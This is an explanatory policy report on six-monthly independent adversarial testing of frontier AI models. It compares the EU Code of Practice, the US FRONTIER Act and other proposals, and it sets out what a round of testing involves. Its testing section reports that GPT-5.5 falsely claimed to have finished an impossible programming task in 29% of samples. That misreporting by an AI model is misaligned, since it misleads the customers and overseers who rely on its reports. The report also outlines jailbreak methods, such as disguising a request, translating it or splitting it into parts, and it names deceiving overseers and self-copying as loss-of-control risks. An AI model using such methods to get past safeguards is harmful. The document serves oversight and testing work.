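# Six-monthly independent adversarial testing of the most capable AI systems

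## What six-monthly independent adversarial testing means

Six-monthly independent adversarial testing is a proposal for governing the most capable AI systems. At least twice a year, testers from outside the company that built a system would attack it as a criminal or a hostile state might, and report what they got it to do. In adversarial testing, skilled people or programs try to make a system fail or do harm. Many in the field call this red teaming, a term AI developers borrowed from military exercises and computer security.

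AI companies already test their own models before release, and several invite outsiders to take part, largely on the company's terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a lopsided relationship in which outside testers work without uniform rules and often in a hurry. Under a six-monthly rule, the company would no longer choose when testing happens. No law appears to impose exactly this rule. The closest equivalent is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies following the Code send the regulator an updated risk report at least every six months.

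### A specimen rule

A drafter could put the whole proposal into one sentence:

> At least once every six months, independent evaluators shall adversarially test every systemic-risk model on the market and the main products that contain it. They shall report their methods and findings to the regulator, with a summary for the public.

That sentence contains five decisions: which systems the rule covers, what the testers attack, who the testers are, how often they attack, and what they report. The first two need the most explanation and have their own headings below. The other three are easier to state, though existing texts differ considerably on them.

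Here, an independent evaluator is a tester outside the developer whose pay, appointment and right to publish do not depend on the result. The AI Act is looser, since the European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to adversarial testing "through internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a company's own staff could do it. Researchers at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, separate four roles in ZEW's *AI Act* proposal: an organiser of the evaluation, a red team that attacks, validators who decide whether the red team really found unwanted behaviour, and the company's development team. They want a different, independent party in each role because otherwise the people who claim a finding might also confirm it.

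The specimen rule fixes the interval between the start of one round of testing and the start of the next. A round runs from agreeing the scope to retesting the repairs. Other proposals are vaguer or more demanding. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a report in Politico, describes a draft from the AI company Anthropic under which registered evaluators would examine a developer and its models "periodically". MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* summarises a framework from the US senator Maria Cantwell that calls for continuous testing. A drafter can also add triggers, which are events such as a new release or a serious incident that require testing whatever the date.

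A rule of this kind could most easily fail at the reporting stage. If the testers send a list of successful attacks only to the company, the company can fix the weaknesses, but nobody else learns about them. Under the EU Code, the company itself writes a Model Report explaining to the EU's AI Office why its model's risks are acceptable, and attaches outside evaluators' reports where they are available and confidentiality allows. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would require a company to publish a redacted version of its yearly audit report and send it to federal officials, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Under the specimen rule, the testers write the report and address it to the regulator, so the company cannot choose which findings to pass on.

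### Which models the rule covers

The specimen rule takes its scope from the EU AI Act, which defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Some of these models have "high-impact capabilities", which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the businesses and products that depend on the model. A systemic-risk model is therefore a general-purpose model at or near the frontier of ability that could cause large-scale harm.

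No one can directly measure whether a model is "at or near the frontier", so the Act adds a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would take about twelve days. Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology advances.

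In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, since estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and adds financial criteria. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, only developers with gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI-related development spending would have to retain an outside organisation for ongoing assessment. A company can calculate a model's training computation before the model exists, which makes it a practical threshold, but it is still a proxy. If a drafter copies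 10^25 into a testing rule with no way to revise it, testers will end up being sent to models that are no longer near the frontier.

Scope also depends on which harms the testers try to bring about, since no team can attack everything. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code names four risks that every company under the chapter must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model makes such an attack or accident easier for people who could not have managed it before, or makes its effects worse.
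- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives its overseers or copies itself.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

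The four risks call for different kinds of test. Three concern misuse by a person, so the tester plays a malicious user. Loss of control is largely about what the model does without a malicious user, so the tester has to build a situation in which the model could misbehave and watch what it does.

### The model and the system around it

A model is a very large set of numbers learned in training, together with the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A system is the model plus everything a company adds to it, including the interface, the tools the model can operate, the instructions it receives before the user types anything, and the filters that check inputs and outputs. Most people only use models as part of a system.

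The same model can pass in one product and fail in another. Suppose a company sells one model in two products. The first is a public chat service in which a separate filter reads every question and answer and blocks those about cultivating dangerous pathogens. The second gives business customers a direct connection to the model without the filter, because the filter kept blocking legitimate laboratory work. A tester finds a disguised wording that the model fails to recognise as dangerous. The model writes the answer in both products, but in the chat service the filter blocks it and the user sees a refusal, while a business customer would receive it. If testers covered only the chat service, they would report a pass, and the company could truthfully cite that result while selling the unfiltered product.

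Tools can also change the result. A model that can only write text may describe how to break into a network, but it may be able to carry out the break-in if the company gives it a command line and an internet connection.

EU law sets separate duties for the model and the system. A company that builds its own model into a product and sells the product still has its duties for the model as well as those for the system, according to the text of the Act at the Future of Life Institute. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models. But under its preamble, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, companies should take account of the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs, because these affect whether safeguards work. (Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully.) Under the chapter's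 glossary, versions with different tools or safeguards count as the same model, and references to a model's risk normally cover its most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and its widely used versions.

The specimen rule names both the bare model and the finished product because testing either alone has a drawback. Testing the finished product examines what the public uses, but the results are less stable. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from model to system to several interacting AI agents brings in more sources of variation. Testing the bare model gives a cleaner measurement, but few people use the model in that form. A useful report under the rule would therefore have to state which version was tested, in which product, and with which safeguards switched on.

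### How adversarial testing differs from other checks

Policy documents tend to put several activities under one label. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), for example, uses "third-party assessment" to cover assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification by outside parties. The differences between these methods become clear when they are all applied to the same claim, such as the claim that a certain model refuses to help anyone produce a dangerous pathogen.

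A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed method of scoring, so that different models can be compared. For example, it might consist of 1,000 dangerous questions, of which the model refuses 990. The score of 99% measures how the model responds to those questions in those words, and can be compared with the score of last year's model. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker, who needs only one answer. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, which improves their chances, but the same defence can block many of their wordings, which reduces them. Still, the calculation shows how a model that refuses almost every question can fail against repeated attempts.

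Adversarial testers try to get at least one harmful answer from a model. In their proposal, ZEW's researchers describe the method as repeatedly interacting with a model to lead it into unwanted behaviour. In the biology case, testers might disguise the question as fiction, translate it, or split it into a dozen innocent-looking parts. With deeper access to the model, they might train it to stop refusing. They typically report a specific method that worked and what the model disclosed. They may still be unable to say whether the disclosed text would help a novice. Finding that out takes an uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with and without the model.

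The two methods are related, and the EU Code lists both benchmarks and red teaming as examples of model evaluation. An audit is less similar. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that they are accurate or meet a standard. Auditors of our biology claim would ask whether the company ran the tests it had promised, who saw the results, and whether anyone approved the release over an objection. They could find that the company had known about a weakness for months, but they would not necessarily discover a new weakness.

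A legal duty to audit does not guarantee adversarial testing, although an audit can include it, and the audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes do involve evaluating the systems themselves. The closest American text to the specimen rule is a discussion draft of June 2026, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) summarises. Under the draft, licensed outside organisations would examine large developers twice a year. They would verify compliance with the law and assess whether the company's safety framework, governance and risk controls are adequate, but nothing in the summary requires them to attack a model. The voluntary document that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 promises work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the words that NPR quotes, which a company could do without allowing adversarial testing.

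A security review asks whether an intruder could get into the company's own network. For the biology claim, it would show whether a thief could copy the model and retrain the copy until it stopped refusing. The Code calls this work "red-teaming" too. In its security appendix, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the red team attacks the company's network and physical access controls. The outside attackers that a company must plan for include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A rule that required only "independent red teaming" could therefore produce a thorough report that covers only the company's network and physical security.

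Monitoring after release means observing what real users do. Staff might notice a working trick on a public forum, or see in the usage records that hundreds of people have begun to send the same odd prompt. This provides evidence about actual attacks, which laboratory tests cannot. But the evidence comes only after the model has begun answering these prompts, and monitoring misses careful users who tell nobody what they have found. Monitoring and testing overlap somewhat, since the Code lists outside evaluators' continuing access to released models under monitoring.

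### Who does the testing

Two of the best-known testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are part of their governments. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter noted that the UK institute recruits well but has no regulation to enforce. The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Both bodies test models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that this work uncovered safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outside testers find problems developers miss, though it comes from developers who had agreed to the tests.

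The other four are private. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit known for measuring how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete on its own. It says it takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry association. Apollo Research, in London, focuses on whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Irregular is a security company whose tests include how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

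Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated to NPR that the whole field amounts to a few dozen organisations worldwide. Testing 15 models twice a year would mean 30 rounds. If the 10^25 threshold came to cover 300 models, the same organisations would face 600 rounds a year.

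## What current laws, codes and bills require

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, companies with the most advanced AI send their regulator an updated risk report every six months. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, a licensed outside organisation would send the regulator an assessment of the company every six months. Neither text requires independent adversarial testing at that interval, though either could lead to it.

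### The EU Code's six-month report

EU regulators presume that a company that signs and follows the Code is complying with the AI Act. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers this a strong incentive to sign. When the Code came out in July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI voiced support, while Meta announced that it would not sign. Meta must still obey the Act, which requires adversarial testing of systemic-risk models. The Act sets no interval for this testing, and the six-month interval appears only in the Code.

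The clock is in Measure 7.6, one of the Code's numbered provisions. If a model is among a signatory's most capable on the EU market, the company must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the text lists three exemptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. (A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. An affordance is something the model's setting allows it to do, such as operate a tool.)
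- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for every systemic risk the company has identified.

The exemption for similarly safe models depends on a comparison with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think it unsafe. The newer model then qualifies if it creates no materially different route to harm, scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk.

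A flagship model that beats its predecessor on those benchmarks will usually fail this test. A modest update might pass, because the glossary treats each version of a model separately in comparisons. A company could therefore arguably use January's version as the reference for July's and rely on benchmark scores to avoid a new round of testing.

An updated report must rest on a full risk assessment, which Measure 1.2 divides into four steps. The company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate", and the company itself first judges which parts those are.

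Adversarial testing is part of the Code's analysis step. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, but the Code lists red teaming only as an example, alongside question sets and uplift studies. However, Appendix 3.3 requires evaluators to check whether the safeguards hold under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training) or further training that removes the model's refusals.

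How hard testers must attack the safeguards depends on how much the company's safety argument relies on them. If a company argues that its model knows too little virology to help anyone make a weapon, the safeguards hardly matter to that argument, so a light attack may be enough. If the company concedes that the model could help and relies on a filter to prevent it, the attack on the filter becomes the most important test in the report.

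Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to conduct evaluations in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions. The first is again for a similarly safe or safer model. The second is for a company that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. That company may proceed without external evaluators, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and justify the lack of external evaluators in the Model Report. Companies could need this exception quite often, because there are only a few dozen testing organisations in the world.

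### How the parts can add up to outside testing

Suppose a company releases its most capable model on 1 February, after a full assessment in which independent evaluators attacked the safeguards. In May it lets the model operate a web browser, and decides that this does not materially undermine its case that the model is safe. If it did, the company would have to finish a new assessment and report before giving customers the browser feature.

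The company must still update its report by 1 August, because the model's affordances have changed since February. It may be able to reuse its February work on nuclear weapons, if a browser makes no difference there, but it can hardly reuse its tests of cyber offence. It therefore evaluates the model again with outsiders taking part, and they attack the safeguards because the company's argument depends on those safeguards. In this case, the Code has led to six-monthly adversarial testing by independent evaluators.

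The sequence of six-monthly reports is easily broken. If the company does not change the model after August, no report is due the following February. If it plans to release a more capable model on 20 August, it can skip the August report. The new model is assessed before release, but the old one may stay on sale with its browser. The six-monthly schedule stops applying to the old model once it is no longer among the company's most capable. If the company looks for outside evaluators and finds none, its own staff do all the work.

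Even when outsiders take part, Appendix 3.5 does not require them to carry out the adversarial testing. They could run a set of test questions while the company's own staff try to break the safeguards, and the company would still have involved independent evaluators.

The Code also requires companies to run lighter evaluations between reports, at "trigger points" that they define themselves, such as a date or an amount of training computation. These evaluations can be automated and need not involve outsiders. As part of monitoring, companies must also give independent evaluators free access to released models. An outside team could therefore attack a released model at any time, but the Code doesn't require anyone to do so.

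### When the model stays the same and the attacks improve

A model's safety depends partly on what attackers know, so a model that is exempt from retesting because it hasn't changed can still become less safe.

Suppose a company tests a model in January, reports that its safeguards stop almost every attempt to obtain instructions for a biological weapon, and then changes nothing. In May, researchers publish a way of disguising requests that defeats similar safeguards on other companies' models. By July, the company's model would still respond to any input as it did in January, but more people would know which inputs to try.

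In July, the company can reasonably claim the exemption for unchanged models, so the scheduled duty lapses. The model's capabilities and affordances are the same, and so are its propensities, if a propensity is a fixed tendency to respond in a certain way.

However, Measure 7.6 also requires the company to update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for the model's safety. Several of the Code's examples fit our case. One is a development that materially improves the state of the art in evaluation, which a new attack method arguably does. Another is a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. The company also had to list in its January report the conditions under which its justification would fail. If it listed a published method of defeating its safeguards, that condition has now been met.

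So the May publication probably requires an update, and with it a full assessment. But this duty is weaker than the calendar duty, because the company only has to update within "a reasonable amount of time", and only if it notices the problem and accepts that it is material. If the researchers had published nothing, and a criminal group had found the same method and kept quiet, the company would have no grounds to update and no calendar date to meet. A scheduled adversarial test would be most useful in that case, because the testers might find the method themselves.

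### What follows from a bad result in Europe

Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access, or withdrawing the model from the market, and then assess the risks again. The company writes its own criteria for "acceptable" but must define them in advance. CSET points out that this prevents the company from quietly changing them just before a release.

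Companies must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of final approval, with only the redactions that national security law requires. A company acting in good faith can delay by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report. The public may see much less, because companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny.

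Under the Act, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore already have a model independently tested, even if the company never signed the Code. But the Commission may choose whether to use this power, and the Act sets no schedule for it.

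### The FRONTIER Act

The closest American text is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the safety provisions in the June discussion draft that proposed twice-yearly examinations, which its sponsors split into separate bills. The Act had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December.

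The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two separate outside reviews. One is a yearly compliance audit of "large" developers, meaning those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI-related development spending over three years. Every large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether the company has followed it. The auditor can therefore report a missed red-team exercise only if the developer committed to one in its framework.

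The six-monthly review covers only "very large" developers, those above the $5 billion revenue threshold. Each must retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO judges whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, while the auditor judges only whether the company followed its own framework. The IVO chooses how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot hold back an unwelcome finding.

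Nothing in the bill requires the IVO to attack the model. The bill defines an assessment as a "review" of adequacy, which an IVO could carry out by reading documents and interviewing staff. The word "red-teaming" appears only in Section 9, in a passage about which subjects state law could no longer cover.

The Under Secretary could still use a single regulation to turn the bill's six-monthly review into the six-monthly adversarial testing described in the specimen rule, without another vote in Congress. The bill would require the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of enactment, and these could include an adversarial test. IVOs would have access to a company's systems as well as its records, and could subcontract the test to specialists. An organisation applying for a licence would have to set out its methods, and the Under Secretary could refuse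 a plan that relied on paperwork alone. A later Under Secretary could remove the testing requirement.

Without such a regulation, IVOs would have mixed incentives to test hard, because a careless IVO could lose its business but would probably not have to pay damages. The Under Secretary must be able to revoke the licence of an IVO whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a proper remedy. But the bill gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they assessed, except for willful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury.

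The bill handles an unchanged model better than the EU Code does. It requires a report every six months even if the model has not changed. If the IVO concludes between reports that new information has invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. In our example, an outside organisation, not the company, would decide whether May's attack method matters. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to check whether a repair worked.

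The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally, which our specimen rule leaves out because it applies to models on the market. The bill's list of harms, however, is shorter than the EU Code's and omits one of the Code's four risks, large-scale manipulation of public opinion. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

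After a report, the company would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether this response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill requires the company to respond to each recommendation, but leaves regulations to set when corrective action becomes mandatory.

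The IVO must refer any finding of imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend development, release or internal use of the model through a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A company that disobeyed would face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and individuals who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

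Companies would have a year to retain an IVO, counting from the day the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the rules took the full 180 days, and a licence followed at once, companies would have until mid-2028. The first six-monthly report could arrive at the end of that year, about two years after enactment. That is a long time for models that change every few months, but the bill does not stop a company from starting earlier.

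### Other federal proposals

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October 2026, also relies on outside evaluators but gives them less support. The press accounts give no fixed interval for their work. According to Reuters, companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could not halt the model on its own and would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to do so.

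The main dispute is over who would qualify as an evaluator. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the journalist Shakeel Hashim's objection that evaluators could certify themselves, without the licensing or standards in the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

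Bullock's objection is serious, because a company choosing between two self-certified evaluators has an obvious reason to prefer the gentler one. Bullock still said on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done. On 20 October, Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would rewrite the wording on which state laws the draft would override, after admitting that the wording was "not precise enough". That change alone would not settle who may evaluate a model or how often.

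Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, has the most demanding schedule. MeriTalk reports that it calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, and for independent audits before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards, and developers would have to give testers the access they need. But the framework is a policy outline, and "continuous" could mean anything from a permanent team of attackers to a program that repeats the same questions every night. Requiring tests at least every six months is less ambitious but much easier to enforce, because anyone can see when a company has missed a deadline.

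The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by U.S. Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the National Security Agency's AI security centre access to a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training), at least 21 days before release. Developers that failed to do so would have seven days to comply before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day. The agency would share security guidance based on its tests, but developers would not have to follow it. The bill would not require anyone to test the model again after release.

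### State laws and the White House accord

While Congress debates, the binding American rules come from the states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and in Illinois, whose SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Annual audits are half as frequent as the six-monthly testing considered in this report, and an audit need not include adversarial testing.

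Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside evaluation of catastrophic risks, so a state legislature could no longer pass the specimen rule. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute targeted by the bill's preemption clause, under which federal law would displace state law. States could still set conditions for the AI systems their own governments buy. California, for example, could refuse to buy any model without a recent independent attack report.

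The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws, because it is voluntary and a company can satisfy it with an auditor who never attacks a model.

### Reviews of procedure and attacks on models

None of these texts explicitly requires independent evaluators to run adversarial tests every six months. The table lists separately how often someone must examine a company and whether anyone must adversarially test its model.

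| Text | Who examines | How often | Must anyone attack the model? | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (voluntary) | Company staff and independent evaluators, with exceptions | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions, and after material changes | Yes, to the extent that the company's case relies on safeguards | The company must reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model |
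| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Independent auditor | Yearly | No | The company publishes a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (bill) | Licensed organisation | At least every six months | No, but regulations could require it | The company responds within 14 days; the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | Periodically | Evaluation of models, with no method given in press accounts | Report of imminent risk within 72 hours; a federal judge can suspend the model |
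| Cantwell's framework (outline) | Government and independent experts | Continuously, with audits before release | Testing, to standards not yet written | Developers disclose material risks |
| Warner's bill | National Security Agency | Once, with access at least 21 days before release | Testing, with no method given | Voluntary guidance |
| California's SB 53 (law) | The company, with public bodies verifying its claims | According to the company's own framework | Left to the company | Disclosure, and reports of serious incidents |

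## What one round of testing involves

A legislator who wanted testers to attack models, not only review paperwork, would have to say what an attack consists of. In a workable round, the testers choose a harm, describe the attacker they will imitate, and decide in advance how much effort to put in and when to stop. They contain the test so that it cannot hurt outsiders, run it, and then grade and report their findings. The company then fixes the flaws, and the testers attack again to see whether the fixes work.

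Most of the important decisions come before the attacks begin. Testers who pick the attacker or the number of hours after seeing early results can make almost any model look safe or dangerous.

### Harm, attacker and effort

"Cyber offence" is too vague to test. It covers both a slightly more convincing scam email and an attack that shuts down a power grid, and a model could help with only one of them. Testers need to name a victim, a kind of damage, and the part of the attack that the model might make easier.

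They also need to describe the attacker's skill, money, time and access. A filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a team of professionals with six months to work on it. Access matters just as much. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, it could read the reasoning of the company's monitoring models, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have neither advantage, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) points out. Testers get this help because it lets them find flaws faster, but they then have to report which flaws an ordinary customer could have reached.

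The result also depends on how much computing the testers let the model use. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it allowed up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt on small tasks and up to 100 million on long ones. The model's performance was still improving at those limits, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), so a tester who set lower limits would have measured weaker performance.

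The rule for when to stop testing also needs care. Testers who stop at their first success learn how long one successful attack takes, but not how many other flaws there are. If they can stop whenever they like, the company can press them to stop once they have gone two weeks without finding a flaw. A sensible compromise is to record the time of the first success and then continue until the agreed hours run out.

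### Capability, safeguards and conduct

A full round needs to test three things: what the model can do with its safeguards off, how well the safeguards resist attack, and what the model does unprompted when it has tools. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, contains examples of all three kinds of test.

A capability test measures what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. Its main difficulty is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompts, computing power and further training. OpenAI gave AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer cyber requests. OpenAI reports that the model solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks when given five attempts at each, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, although the margins of error overlap. It also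 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Because the simulated network had no active defenders, AISI concluded only that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once it had a way in.

In a safeguard test, testers check whether an attacker can access that ability in the product on sale. For GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, OpenAI found that experts who kept trying could make the model itself give forbidden answers. But a classifier, a separate AI system that checks what goes into and comes out of the model, identified the high-priority attacks. The final version of the product blocked all the severe attacks that the testers had confirmed.

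A conduct test examines how a model behaves when the user is not malicious. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests for hidden misbehaviour.

A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. For example, a filter that blocks criminals may not stop a model from misreporting its own work to an honest customer.

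### A scope for cyber offence

Here is how testers might write down the scope for one risk before starting. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Scope |
|---|---|
| Harm | Someone uses the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records |
| Attacker | One person with ordinary IT skills and no experience of writing attack code, with €20,000 and three months, using the public product or a paid developer connection |
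| Versions | The current model with its cyber safeguards off, and every product on sale with its safeguards on |
| Effort | Ten attempts at each simulated hospital network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt; 400 hours of expert attack on the safeguards; 200 runs in which the model has tools and an honest task |
| Stopping rule | Testers use the full allowance even after a success, but stop at once if anything leaves the test network |
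| Capability finding | With safeguards off, the model gets from a first foothold to the patient records at least once in ten attempts, with no person choosing the steps |
| Safeguard finding | One method gets working help with at least four of eight forbidden steps from a product on sale, and weaker, freely available tools could not have given the same help |
| Conduct finding | The model attacks, deceives or opens an account with anyone outside its permitted targets, whether or not it succeeds |

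One success in ten attempts is enough for a capability finding because an attacker can try again. By this standard, GPT-5.5's single success on AISI's corporate network would count. That would not show that the product was dangerous, which depends on whether its safeguards stop criminals from using that capability.

The scope also has to change as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) said that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Testers would learn little by checking whether such a model can get into a badly defended hospital network, so they would do better to spend most of their hours on its safeguards and conduct.

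The conduct test checks whether the model would attack someone it shouldn't. To find this out before the model attacks a real company or person, the testers have to build a fake outside world inside the sealed network, with decoy companies and people.

### How well safeguards have held up

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. The experts look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one in every system they had tested.

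The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

This is progress, but the two times measure different kinds of work. In the first test, the expert found and exploited a weakness that was already public, while in the second the expert had to invent an attack. This suggests that the second company had dealt with the known attacks, and that inventing a new one took a day's work. If someone published the new attack, the next attacker might again need only minutes.

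Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found it much easier to get other kinds of harmful request through. Basic, widely available methods worked on some very recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reached the same conclusion and said it took about five hours to break one model's biological safeguards.

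In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers report a much longer test of their own classifiers, in which attackers spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attack that got only seven answers would have failed, although seven detailed answers about a weapon could be very useful to an attacker. The 1,700 hours therefore aren't comparable with AISI's seven hours unless both teams use the same definition of success.

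Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Fable 5 model three weeks after launch. However, the model was unavailable to the public for most of that time.

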